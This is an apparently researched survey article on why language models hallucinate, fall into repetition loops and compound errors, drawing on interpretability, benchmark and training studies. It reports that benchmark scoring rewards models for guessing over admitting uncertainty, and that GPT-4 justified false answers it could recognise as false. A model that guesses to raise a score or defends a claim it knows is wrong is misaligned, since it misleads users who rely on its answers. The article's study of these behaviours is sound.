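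People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the *fewest* relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the sampled questions that had many relevant documents. Removing the documents also shrank the corpus and shortened training by about 30%, which may explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it.

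These results suggest that the singleton rate is far below the real error rate. In the theory, a model can learn a fact from a single example, but BLOOM failed on three-quarters of the questions with around ten relevant documents. Accuracy rose only slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need around a quadrillion parameters to reach competitive accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Letting the model look up a relevant document worked much better. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that failures on rare facts have persisted even as larger models have improved on average.

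The theory has more trouble explaining invented references. Authors advertise their work, so most publications appear many times on the web, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Yet by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with AI-fabricated citations, according to Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work, suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is plausible, but it is a different explanation from the singleton rate.

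### How a model recognises what it doesn't know

The theorem gives an average rate, so it can't explain why a model got one particular question wrong. Researchers have to look inside the network for that. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise.

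Researchers asked two Gemma 2 models about films, cities, songs and basketball players. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some features in the middle layers were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. In the smaller model, one feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men", but not to "Michael Jordan" or "12 Angry Men".

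Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the network's weights made the model decline much less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

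The researchers had found these features in the base model, before any training to decline questions. So the network could already tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and fine-tuning seems to have connected this ability to refusals. A base model may therefore fail to abstain mainly because it hasn't been trained to, rather than because it lacks the necessary information.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more interpretable replacement for parts of the network, containing 30 million features, and traced which features influenced which others. They then tested their hypotheses by changing features in the original model.

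Lindsey and colleagues asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. Without the formatting that marks a conversation, the model continued the text like a base model and named pickleball. With that formatting, its output was an apology stating that it had no record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that the conversation format turns on by default. For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

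When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened them for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified" instead of "basketball". But strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. The team concludes that it has found only part of the mechanism.

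This mechanism may explain one invented reference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy's name, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline in his case too. Recognising the name apparently led the model to respond as if it had the answer.

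This is a much more specific explanation than a lack of data, and interventions support it. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Kalai is also a well-known researcher, so DeepSeek may have invented his birthday for the same reason. Or the training text may have included his birthday but the network hadn't learned it, or post-training may have taught the model to guess. We can't tell which of these explanations is right from the three wrong dates alone.

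### Tests that reward guessing

If a base model can already recognise unfamiliar names, post-training should be able to prevent most invented facts. But in November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers. They argue that this behaviour persists because of the tests developers use to compare models.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing never lowers its expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks that the 2025 paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit, which could be less than a flawed answer received. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored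 slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors.

Their remedy is to tell the model how much an error costs. With a confidence threshold $t$, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, answering is worth

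$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points.

In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tested whether such scoring would favour a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers a question twice, checks whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows its average SimpleQA scores with and without this check:

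| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score with stated penalty of 1 | Same score with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, but would adopt it for all of them if they used the penalty. The check improved every score even when the researchers deducted points without telling the model. Announcing the penalty also raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18, because the model could adjust how often it guessed.

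The experiment shows what the scores reward, but not that they caused the hallucinations. Testing that would require training the same model under both scoring rules and comparing the results. Scoring probably affects behaviour most directly through reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, training will reinforce lucky guesses and never reinforce abstaining.

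### Do models follow the stated penalty?

The four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this in 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so the models were responding to the option to abstain, and the threshold had almost no effect.

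In another test, Moon told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Poor knowledge of their own abilities therefore can't be the only reason they fail to follow the rule. The *Nature* results suggest that larger models may do better, though Moon cites earlier work in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

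The wording of the reward also matters. One prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for an error, so answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. According to Moon's summary, models reacted much more to the reward for abstaining than to the size of the penalty.

Training on stated thresholds hasn't reliably solved the problem either. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B this way, but the model didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that used thresholds from the whole range and also failed, which the researchers behind it blamed on noise in the training signal. So changing the tests may remove an incentive to guess, but developers would still have to work out how to train a model to respond to the new incentive.

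### Hallucination rates in 2026

Published hallucination rates are easy to misread because they often leave out the questions that a model gets right. The AA-Omniscience test, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists these rates for June as 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. A rate of 94% means that the model rarely abstains when it fails to answer correctly, not that 94% of its answers are false.

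GPT-5.5 fits well with the argument about scoring. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reported that the model led Artificial Analysis's general ranking in April, so its tendency to guess evidently didn't keep it from ranking first.

By November, the best result was much lower. Voss gives a rate of 4.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an updated version of the test, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. It also led the general ranking, so a model can now be highly capable and still abstain. But Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports an overall score of only 54, on a scale from −100 to 100. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as the scale suggests, the model answered somewhat more than half the questions correctly and abstained on most of the others.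 It still lacked many of the facts but seldom invented them, as one would expect if not knowing and guessing are separate problems.

Short factual questions are also easier to judge than long answers. HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, uses three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in that test, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. On research questions, searching cut its rate of non-existent references from 38.6% to 7%, and the rate at which its sources failed to support its claims from 83.9% to 29.5%. For many of the remaining unsupported claims, the model had found a real source but misreported it, so a gap in its training text can't be the whole explanation.

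## Text that repeats in a loop

A loop is easy to spot, unlike an invented fact. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model continued with a study by researchers from the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México, then repeated the university's name over and over, separated by slashes. The prompt had not asked for repetition, so this failure differs from the one where a model told to repeat one word drifts into unrelated text.

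Researchers class loops as a form of text degeneration, a term that also covers bland and incoherent output. They have found experimental evidence for four causes of loops: the decoding method, the training text, copying mechanisms in the network and errors in what the model learned.

### Always taking the likeliest token

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large write 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods. They counted a passage as looping if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times in a row.

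| Decoding method | Passages ending in a loop |
| --- | --- |
| Greedy | 73.7% |
| Beam search with 16 partial texts | 28.9% |
| Top-k of 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.9% |
| Top-k of 40 | 0.8% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.7% |
| Top-p of 0.95 | 0.4% |
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 0.2% |
| Human-written text | 0.3% |

The model was the same throughout, so the decoding method caused these differences. But avoiding loops isn't enough to make text good, since the output at temperature 1 was often barely coherent.

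The model assigns a higher probability to a loop than to normal prose. Holtzman and colleagues found that human-written text had a much lower average probability per token than the loops, so they rejected the explanation that beam search loops because it misses better, more probable texts. They also found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it is repeated, even for most phrases they picked at random. Decoding therefore explains why a model loops under one setting and not another, but not why it gives repetition such a high probability.

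*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) examines why a model can't leave a loop once it has started. Suppose the repeated phrase is 20 tokens long and the model gives each token in it a probability of 0.95. If the program draws from the full distribution, the chance of completing another copy is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the loop will probably break soon. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the loop's next token reaches the threshold on its own, so the program discards every alternative at every step. The loop can't end unless one of those probabilities falls below 0.9.

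Chen and Wang measured this on eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters by repeating passages up to 200 times. During the last ten repetitions, top-p sampling at 0.9 made it impossible to leave the loop for 71–100% of the passages, while sampling from the full distribution always kept it possible. So top-p sampling makes loops much rarer than greedy decoding does, but it can also make the remaining ones permanent.

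Many programs for running open models also penalise repetition directly. A popular penalty called DRY lowers the score of any token that would extend a word-for-word match with earlier text, by more as the match gets longer. To protect formatting, it ends a match at every newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so a loop of short list items or data records never builds up a large penalty. Chen and Wang added a second penalty that counts how often the same continuation has already occurred. In 1,800 structured texts from five models, this cut loops from 167 to 34, and none of the 34 ran on to the length limit.

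### Repetition in the training text

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, blame loops on language itself. They start with a simplified model in which each word depends only on the word before it. A matrix $B$ holds the probabilities, with $B_{ij}$ as the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$. Their measure of how readily such a model repeats itself is

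$$R=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\text{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\zeta$ is the share of nonzero entries in $B$, so $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The trace, $\text{tr}(B^{2k})$, adds up every word's probability of coming back to itself after $2k$ steps, enough to go twice around a loop of $k$ words.

With greedy decoding, every word has exactly one successor, so $\zeta n$ is 1, the terms needn't shrink, and $R$ can be infinite. Since the vocabulary is also finite, the text must either end or return to a word it has already used, and from there it repeats forever.

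Fu and colleagues conclude from upper bounds on $R$ that the main cause of repetition is "high-inflow" words, which many other words predict with high probability, so the text keeps returning to them. Merging each such word with its usual predecessor into a single token reduced repetition in their experiments.

The weak point is the step from this simple model to a real one. A transformer's predictions depend on all the earlier text, so returning to the same word doesn't force the same continuation. Fu and colleagues extend their result by assuming that a real model's probabilities differ from the simple model's only by small, independent random amounts. But a phrase becomes steadily more probable as it repeats, which is a systematic effect of the earlier text, not random noise.

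*Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) proposes that repetition within training documents causes models to repeat themselves. The researchers measured repetition as the share of adjacent word pairs that repeat an earlier pair. In "the cat saw the cat", one of the four pairs is a repeat, so the score is 25%. They sorted the text in each of five collections by this score, divided each collection into six parts of equal length and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Within each collection, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. With greedy decoding, their output was more than ten times as repetitive as the training text.

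Repetitive documents may differ from others in subject or style, so Li and colleagues also ran an experiment on the complete collections. During training they hid 60% of the repeated word sequences from the model's attention, so that it couldn't rely on them to predict the next word. In a control run they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The table shows the share of repeated pairs in text that the models then wrote with greedy decoding:

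| Training text | Normal training | Random words hidden | Repeated words hidden | Human text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia articles | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Legal documents | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Web pages | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

All these models had the same training objective and the same decoding method, so neither is enough to produce severe repetition. The control shows that the improvement didn't come from hiding words in general.

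The treatment also made the models worse at predicting real text. On Wikipedia, perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss) rose from 22.0 to 28.3. To find out what the models had lost, Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs. About half were repeated for grammatical reasons, a quarter because of the document's subject, and a quarter because English has few other ways to express the idea, as with "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence made a noticeable difference only for words related to the subject. An article about generals will probably mention them again, so a model that learns to copy such words gets a lower loss.

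This experiment changed only what the model could learn from the training text, not the text itself. It shows that severe loops depend on the model learning to copy from repetitive text, which involves both the data and the network.

Li and colleagues also argue that other explanations reduce to theirs. Without any merging, the repetition score was 47.1%. Merging all high-inflow pairs lowered it to 41.9%, and merging only the repetitive ones, about a quarter of the total, gave a close result of 43.6%. Merging an equally large random selection raised the score to 52.4%. This is good evidence against high inflow as the main cause.

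Their second comparison is less convincing. A training method that discourages the model from reusing any earlier word cut the score to 12.5%. Applying the method only to repeated words gave 17.5%, but applying it to the same number of random earlier words gave 23.0%, which is still less than half the original score. Much of the benefit therefore didn't depend on targeting repetition.

The pattern also appeared in a larger model. Llama 2 7B's score fell from 47.8% to 15.1% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition. Fine-tuning on more repetitive instruction data made from Wikipedia raised the score to 54.1%. Increasing model size reduced repetition less reliably. In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

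### Copying inside the network

Induction heads are a known mechanism for the copying that Li and colleagues tried to prevent. An induction head is an attention head that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If the text so far is "c d e c d e", the head at the final "e" attends to the second "c", which makes another "c" more likely. These heads also help a model continue a pattern from examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning.

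In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that take part in loops. They collected 1,000 looping texts from each of four models with about 2 or 3 billion parameters, then compared each neuron's average activity over the 30 tokens before the repetition began and the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activity kept growing as the loop continued. Most were in the last layer, with a second cluster in the middle of the network.

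Hiraoka and Inui then set these neurons to zero from the point where a loop would begin. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings. Switching off random neurons had much less effect. Making the repetition neurons more active in normal text produced new loops. In one example, the model finished its sentence and then began copying text from before the intervention. But making random neurons more active also caused many loops, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the network in general. The researchers estimate that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the problem, and they leave the rest unexplained.

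*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (Doan, Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) tested both components in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the 3% of attention heads that behaved most like induction heads sharply reduced loops. Switching off more of them brought some loops back, and switching off random heads also reduced loops slightly. Removing repetition neurons in the last layers cut loops by up to 40%.

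Both interventions damaged in-context learning. The model saw ten labelled examples and had to recognise patterns such as "X H X H". Removing the induction heads lowered the share of patterns it recognised by 53 to 77 percentage points, depending on the task, and removing the late repetition neurons lowered it by 38 to 68 points. Removing the repetition neurons in the middle layers reduced loops with much less damage. Scores fell by at most 7 points on these tasks and by less than one point on a standard measure of translation quality.

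Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate the repetition neurons, which reproduce it. They base this on the finding that removing both did more damage than removing either alone, with losses above 90 points on three of the five tasks. But if the heads and neurons formed a simple chain, removing either should do about as much damage as removing both, so the result would fit two partly separate routes to repetition at least as well.

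Mahaut and Franzon (2025) give another reason to doubt that a single mechanism causes all repetition, in *Repetitions are not all alike*. They prompted Pythia 1.4B with the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences, and 82% of these prompts led to repetition under greedy decoding. They then made a second set of prompts, each consisting only of the repeated phrase written twice. The model produced exactly the same loops from both sets.

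The loops that followed ordinary text looked identical to those that followed the doubled phrase, but the model produced them differently. After ordinary text, the model's confidence was high from the first repetition, and many attention heads each contributed a little. After the doubled phrase, its confidence started low and rose quickly, and a few heads contributed most of the effect. Two heads were active in both conditions, while others promoted the loop in only one. Under top-p sampling, loops that began in ordinary text usually changed into other loops, while those that began with the doubled phrase often stayed the same.

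Mahaut and Franzon estimated each head's contribution from its output and didn't switch any heads off, so how much each loop depends on its particular heads is uncertain. The prompts also differ in how much other text they contain, which could explain part of the difference in confidence. In the smallest model they tried, with 70 million parameters, the same two heads dominated in both conditions.

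### Loops in reasoning models

By 2023 loops were fairly rare in chatbots such as ChatGPT, but they returned with reasoning models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, with 20 answers per problem at each temperature. The researchers counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. They chose a strict threshold because, with 10 tokens and 10 appearances, nearly all the additional cases they checked were harmless, such as an algebraic expression that the solution needed repeatedly.

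All nine models looped with greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on reasoning written by the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its answers, while QwQ-32B looped in only 4%. If the small model had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities perfectly, it would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. The small model looped in 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of its answers to easy ones.

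The two Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they were about to present it.

In one problem, the letters A to L are randomly paired into six two-letter words, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The student counted the possible pairings correctly, then kept repeating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off just before the final loop and had both models continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time, and the teacher never did. At a temperature of 0.7, 34 of the teacher's 50 continuations contained a useful insight, compared with 1 of the student's 50, as judged by GPT-5.

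Their Proposition 3.1 explains how a student can come to prefer such restatements. Suppose there are $n$ equally common situations, each with its own correct next step. In every situation, the teacher takes the correct step with probability $1-p$ and otherwise falls back on the same easy step, such as restating a fact. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use one set of probabilities for all of them. If $q_0$ is its probability for the easy step and $q_i$ its probability for the correct step in situation $i$, its average loss is

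$$L=-p\log q_0-\frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

The loss is lowest when $q_0=p$ and every $q_i=(1-p)/n$. With $p=0.3$ and five situations, the teacher makes progress 70% of the time. The student also gives the easy step a probability of 0.3, but it splits the other 0.7 among five correct steps, giving each 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy step, and if that step returns the model to where it was, the model will pick it again. With two situations, each correct step would have a probability of 0.35 and greedy decoding would still move forward, so a loop at $p=0.3$ requires at least three situations.

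The same numbers show why Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. At temperature 1 the student sometimes leaves the loop, but it takes the correct step only 14% of the time instead of 70%. If every wrong step leads back to the same point, it needs about seven attempts on average instead of one or two. Raising the temperature further can't bring the correct step above one in six, because there are six options and the student gives the five hard ones equal probability. Similarly, real students rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote longer answers than their teacher.

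The proposition describes an extreme case, in which the student can't distinguish the situations at all. Nobody can list the possible next steps in a real proof with their probabilities, so Pipis and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers on an artificial path-finding task. The predicted loops appeared. They also found a second mechanism, in which small errors in the model's probabilities kept favouring the same steps even when others were equally good. This resembles another of the student's answers, in which it reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times.

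That answer also helps separate what starts a loop from what keeps it going. When the teacher took over at the first contradiction, it found the mistake and solved the problem in all five attempts. When it took over much later, after the student had been repeating itself, it looped in all five. So repetition in the context can cause even a model that would rarely start a loop itself to continue one.

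*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) partly contradicts this account. Its benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. Loops of digits occurred in all types of models, but loops of statements occurred mainly in reasoning models. Statement loops made up 45% of one reasoning model's answers, but less than 3% for every open model without reasoning training. They typically began when a model was stuck and kept reconsidering with words like "But" and "Wait". The model repeated the same ideas in different words before it repeated itself exactly. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025, looped on 5–7% of the tasks.

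These findings fit the idea of an easy step that makes no progress. But Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and either model size or training on another model's answers, and conclude that limited capacity isn't the cause. Their figures on size are mixed. Among three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the larger ones looped less, from 62% of the tasks at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, while three Qwen3 models between 8 and 32 billion all looped on about 30%. Size may matter less when the tasks are hard for every model in the comparison.

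### Different models trained on the same text

If repetitive training text fully explained looping, models of similar size trained on the same text should behave alike. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested 17 existing models by giving each one two random tokens, adding the most likely next token, dropping the oldest one, and repeating. A model's score is the share of 96 such starts that end with a single token, often a newline, repeating forever.

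Four of the smaller models all trained on the Pile:

| Model | Parameters | Design | Starts ending in one repeated token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | 160 million | Transformer | 43% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | Transformer | 5% |
| RWKV-4 | 169 million | Recurrent | 0% |
| Mamba | 130 million | Recurrent | 0% |

The difference between Pythia and GPT-Neo persisted in larger versions. In the two larger GPT-Neo models, the newline was the most common end point, as it was for Pythia, but the models rarely stayed on it. Both families are transformers, so the type of network can't be the whole reason either.

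This is an observational study by a single independent researcher, Vera Zúñiga, who acknowledges its limits. It holds the text and the approximate size constant, but not the tokeniser, the order of the data or the training settings, so it can't show what caused the difference. Among the model families trained on the Pile, only Pythia had high scores. The test uses no prompt, and a prefix of nine tokens can change the result completely. Zúñiga hasn't established any connection between the test results and loops in normal text, and says the comparison can't refute a training experiment like the one by Li and colleagues.

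The score counts only cycles of a single token, so a model with a low score can still get stuck in longer loops. Every model in this test must eventually enter a cycle, because it always takes the likeliest next token and there are only finitely many pairs of tokens.

### Which explanations compete

Most of these explanations describe different parts of one process. Training text contains useful repetition, so the network learns to copy. Copying makes a phrase more probable each time it appears, and a decoding method that favours likely tokens turns this into a loop. Intervening at any of these points reduces loops, so the success of one remedy doesn't count against the other explanations. Errors in learning also help explain why a model starts to repeat itself where it should have moved on.

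High-inflow words and repetitive documents are competing explanations for which feature of the training text causes loops, and the evidence favours repetitive documents. Part of that evidence is the merging experiment. In addition, Vera Zúñiga found that the tokens where models ended up were high-inflow words in 12 of 13 cases, but had more inflow than tokens of similar frequency in only one of the 13, so they were probably just common tokens.

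The stronger claim by Li and colleagues, that repetition in the data is the fundamental cause, also conflicts with the results on reasoning models. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from text written by a teacher model that seldom loops, yet it loops far more often than its teacher. The training text may have taught it to restate and backtrack, but something else must have made it repeat itself endlessly. One plausible cause, proposed by Pipis and colleagues, is that the student failed to learn the harder steps. The best test would be to train students of several sizes on the same reasoning, with and without the restatements, and count how often each one loops.

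## Failures blamed on writing from left to right

A model that has started to loop can't delete what it has written, so its own repetitions become part of the text it continues. Some critics believe that writing one token at a time, from left to right, has much wider consequences. They argue that a model that writes this way will almost certainly go wrong in long answers, can't plan ahead, and learns facts in only one direction.

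Writing from left to right can't by itself cause these failures. The chain rule of probability, which pre-training relies on, expresses the probability of any text exactly as a product of next-token probabilities. If a poet always wrote the last line first, a perfect next-token predictor could still produce the same poems, with the same probabilities, from the first line to the last. It would have to work out the last line before writing the first word, which may take a great deal of computation but is mathematically possible.

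Bachmann and Nagarajan argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) that critics need to separate two ways a model can fail. It may have learned good next-token probabilities but still go wrong when it continues from its own output. Or it may have learned bad probabilities because of teacher forcing, which shows the model the correct earlier tokens during training.

### The argument from compounding errors

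The best-known criticism of the way models write comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer irreparably off course. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 0.01 and $n$ is 1,000, this is about one in 23,000. At this error rate, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, according to Miranda (2026) in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. Better training can lower $e$. At 0.001, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time, but a long enough answer would still almost certainly fail. LeCun made this argument in 2023. He repeated that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

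The algebra is correct, but Miranda points out that it assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

The assumption about recovery probably matters most. Miranda proposes comparing the formula with a model in which a text can go off course and come back. Suppose that at each token, a text that is on course has a 1% chance of going off, and one that is off course has a 10% chance of coming back. After 1,000 tokens, the probability that the text is on course is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, and it hardly changes as the text gets longer. This model is suitable when only the final result matters, as in a calculation where the language model can detect a bad step and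 redo it. It is less suitable for a biography, in which every sentence should be true.

The error rate is probably not constant either. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most of the risk lies in a few key tokens, while grammar and context largely determine the other tokens. If a 1,000-token answer has ten key tokens, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, and the other tokens are always correct, the whole answer will be correct about 60% of the time.

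The improvement depends on the further assumption that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, not on concentrating the errors. If the same expected number of errors were spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens, the answer would be correct slightly more often, 61% of the time. The assumption about key tokens is plausible for an essay that develops one idea, but less so for a list of dates, where each new entry could be wrong.

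Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that LeCun's formula can also support optimism. If each step of a task succeeds with probability $p$, the number of steps a model can complete with an overall success rate of $s$ is

$$H=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Raising the per-step accuracy $p$ from 99% to 99.9% extends the length of task a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. An improvement that looks trivial on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

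They also measured how many steps models could manage. The prompt contained a table assigning a number to each word, then a list of words whose numbers the model had to add up. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If LeCun's assumptions held, GPT-5's error rate would be about one in 10,000 per word, and presumably lower per token.

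Leading models have since improved enough that, by late 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This work takes many thousands of tokens, so errors that ruin the result must be extremely rare. One reason is that models can recover from mistakes. A coding model can run its program, read the error message and fix the code, and Claude has even recovered from tokens corrupted by faulty serving software. The formula's predictions about what language models can do have been wrong so far, though it may describe a model that never checks its work.

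### Errors that lead to more errors

Errors aren't independent, which sometimes helps the model, but one error can also make the next more likely. This makes recovery harder, but it can't lower LeCun's figure, because in his formula the first error already ruins the answer.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning. The questions asked whether a number is prime, whether a chain of flights connects two cities, or whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and then justified that answer. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 9,677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685.

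The researchers then asked each model, in new conversations, whether its false justifications were true. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own, including the claim that 13 divides 9,677, and ChatGPT rejected 67%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of these errors. Zhang and colleagues argue that a transformer can't do enough sequential computation to answer such questions in a single token, so the opening word is often wrong. The most natural continuation is then a justification of that answer, even if no true one exists.

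GPT-4 answered 17% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 40%. These scores may exaggerate the problem, because every question of a given type had the same correct answer. A model that tended to start with the wrong word would get nearly all of them wrong, whatever its ability.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the error rate to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. The models still wrote from left to right, but the working now came before the answer. Snowballing still occurred, and about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained false claims that it could identify as false when asked about them separately. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference.

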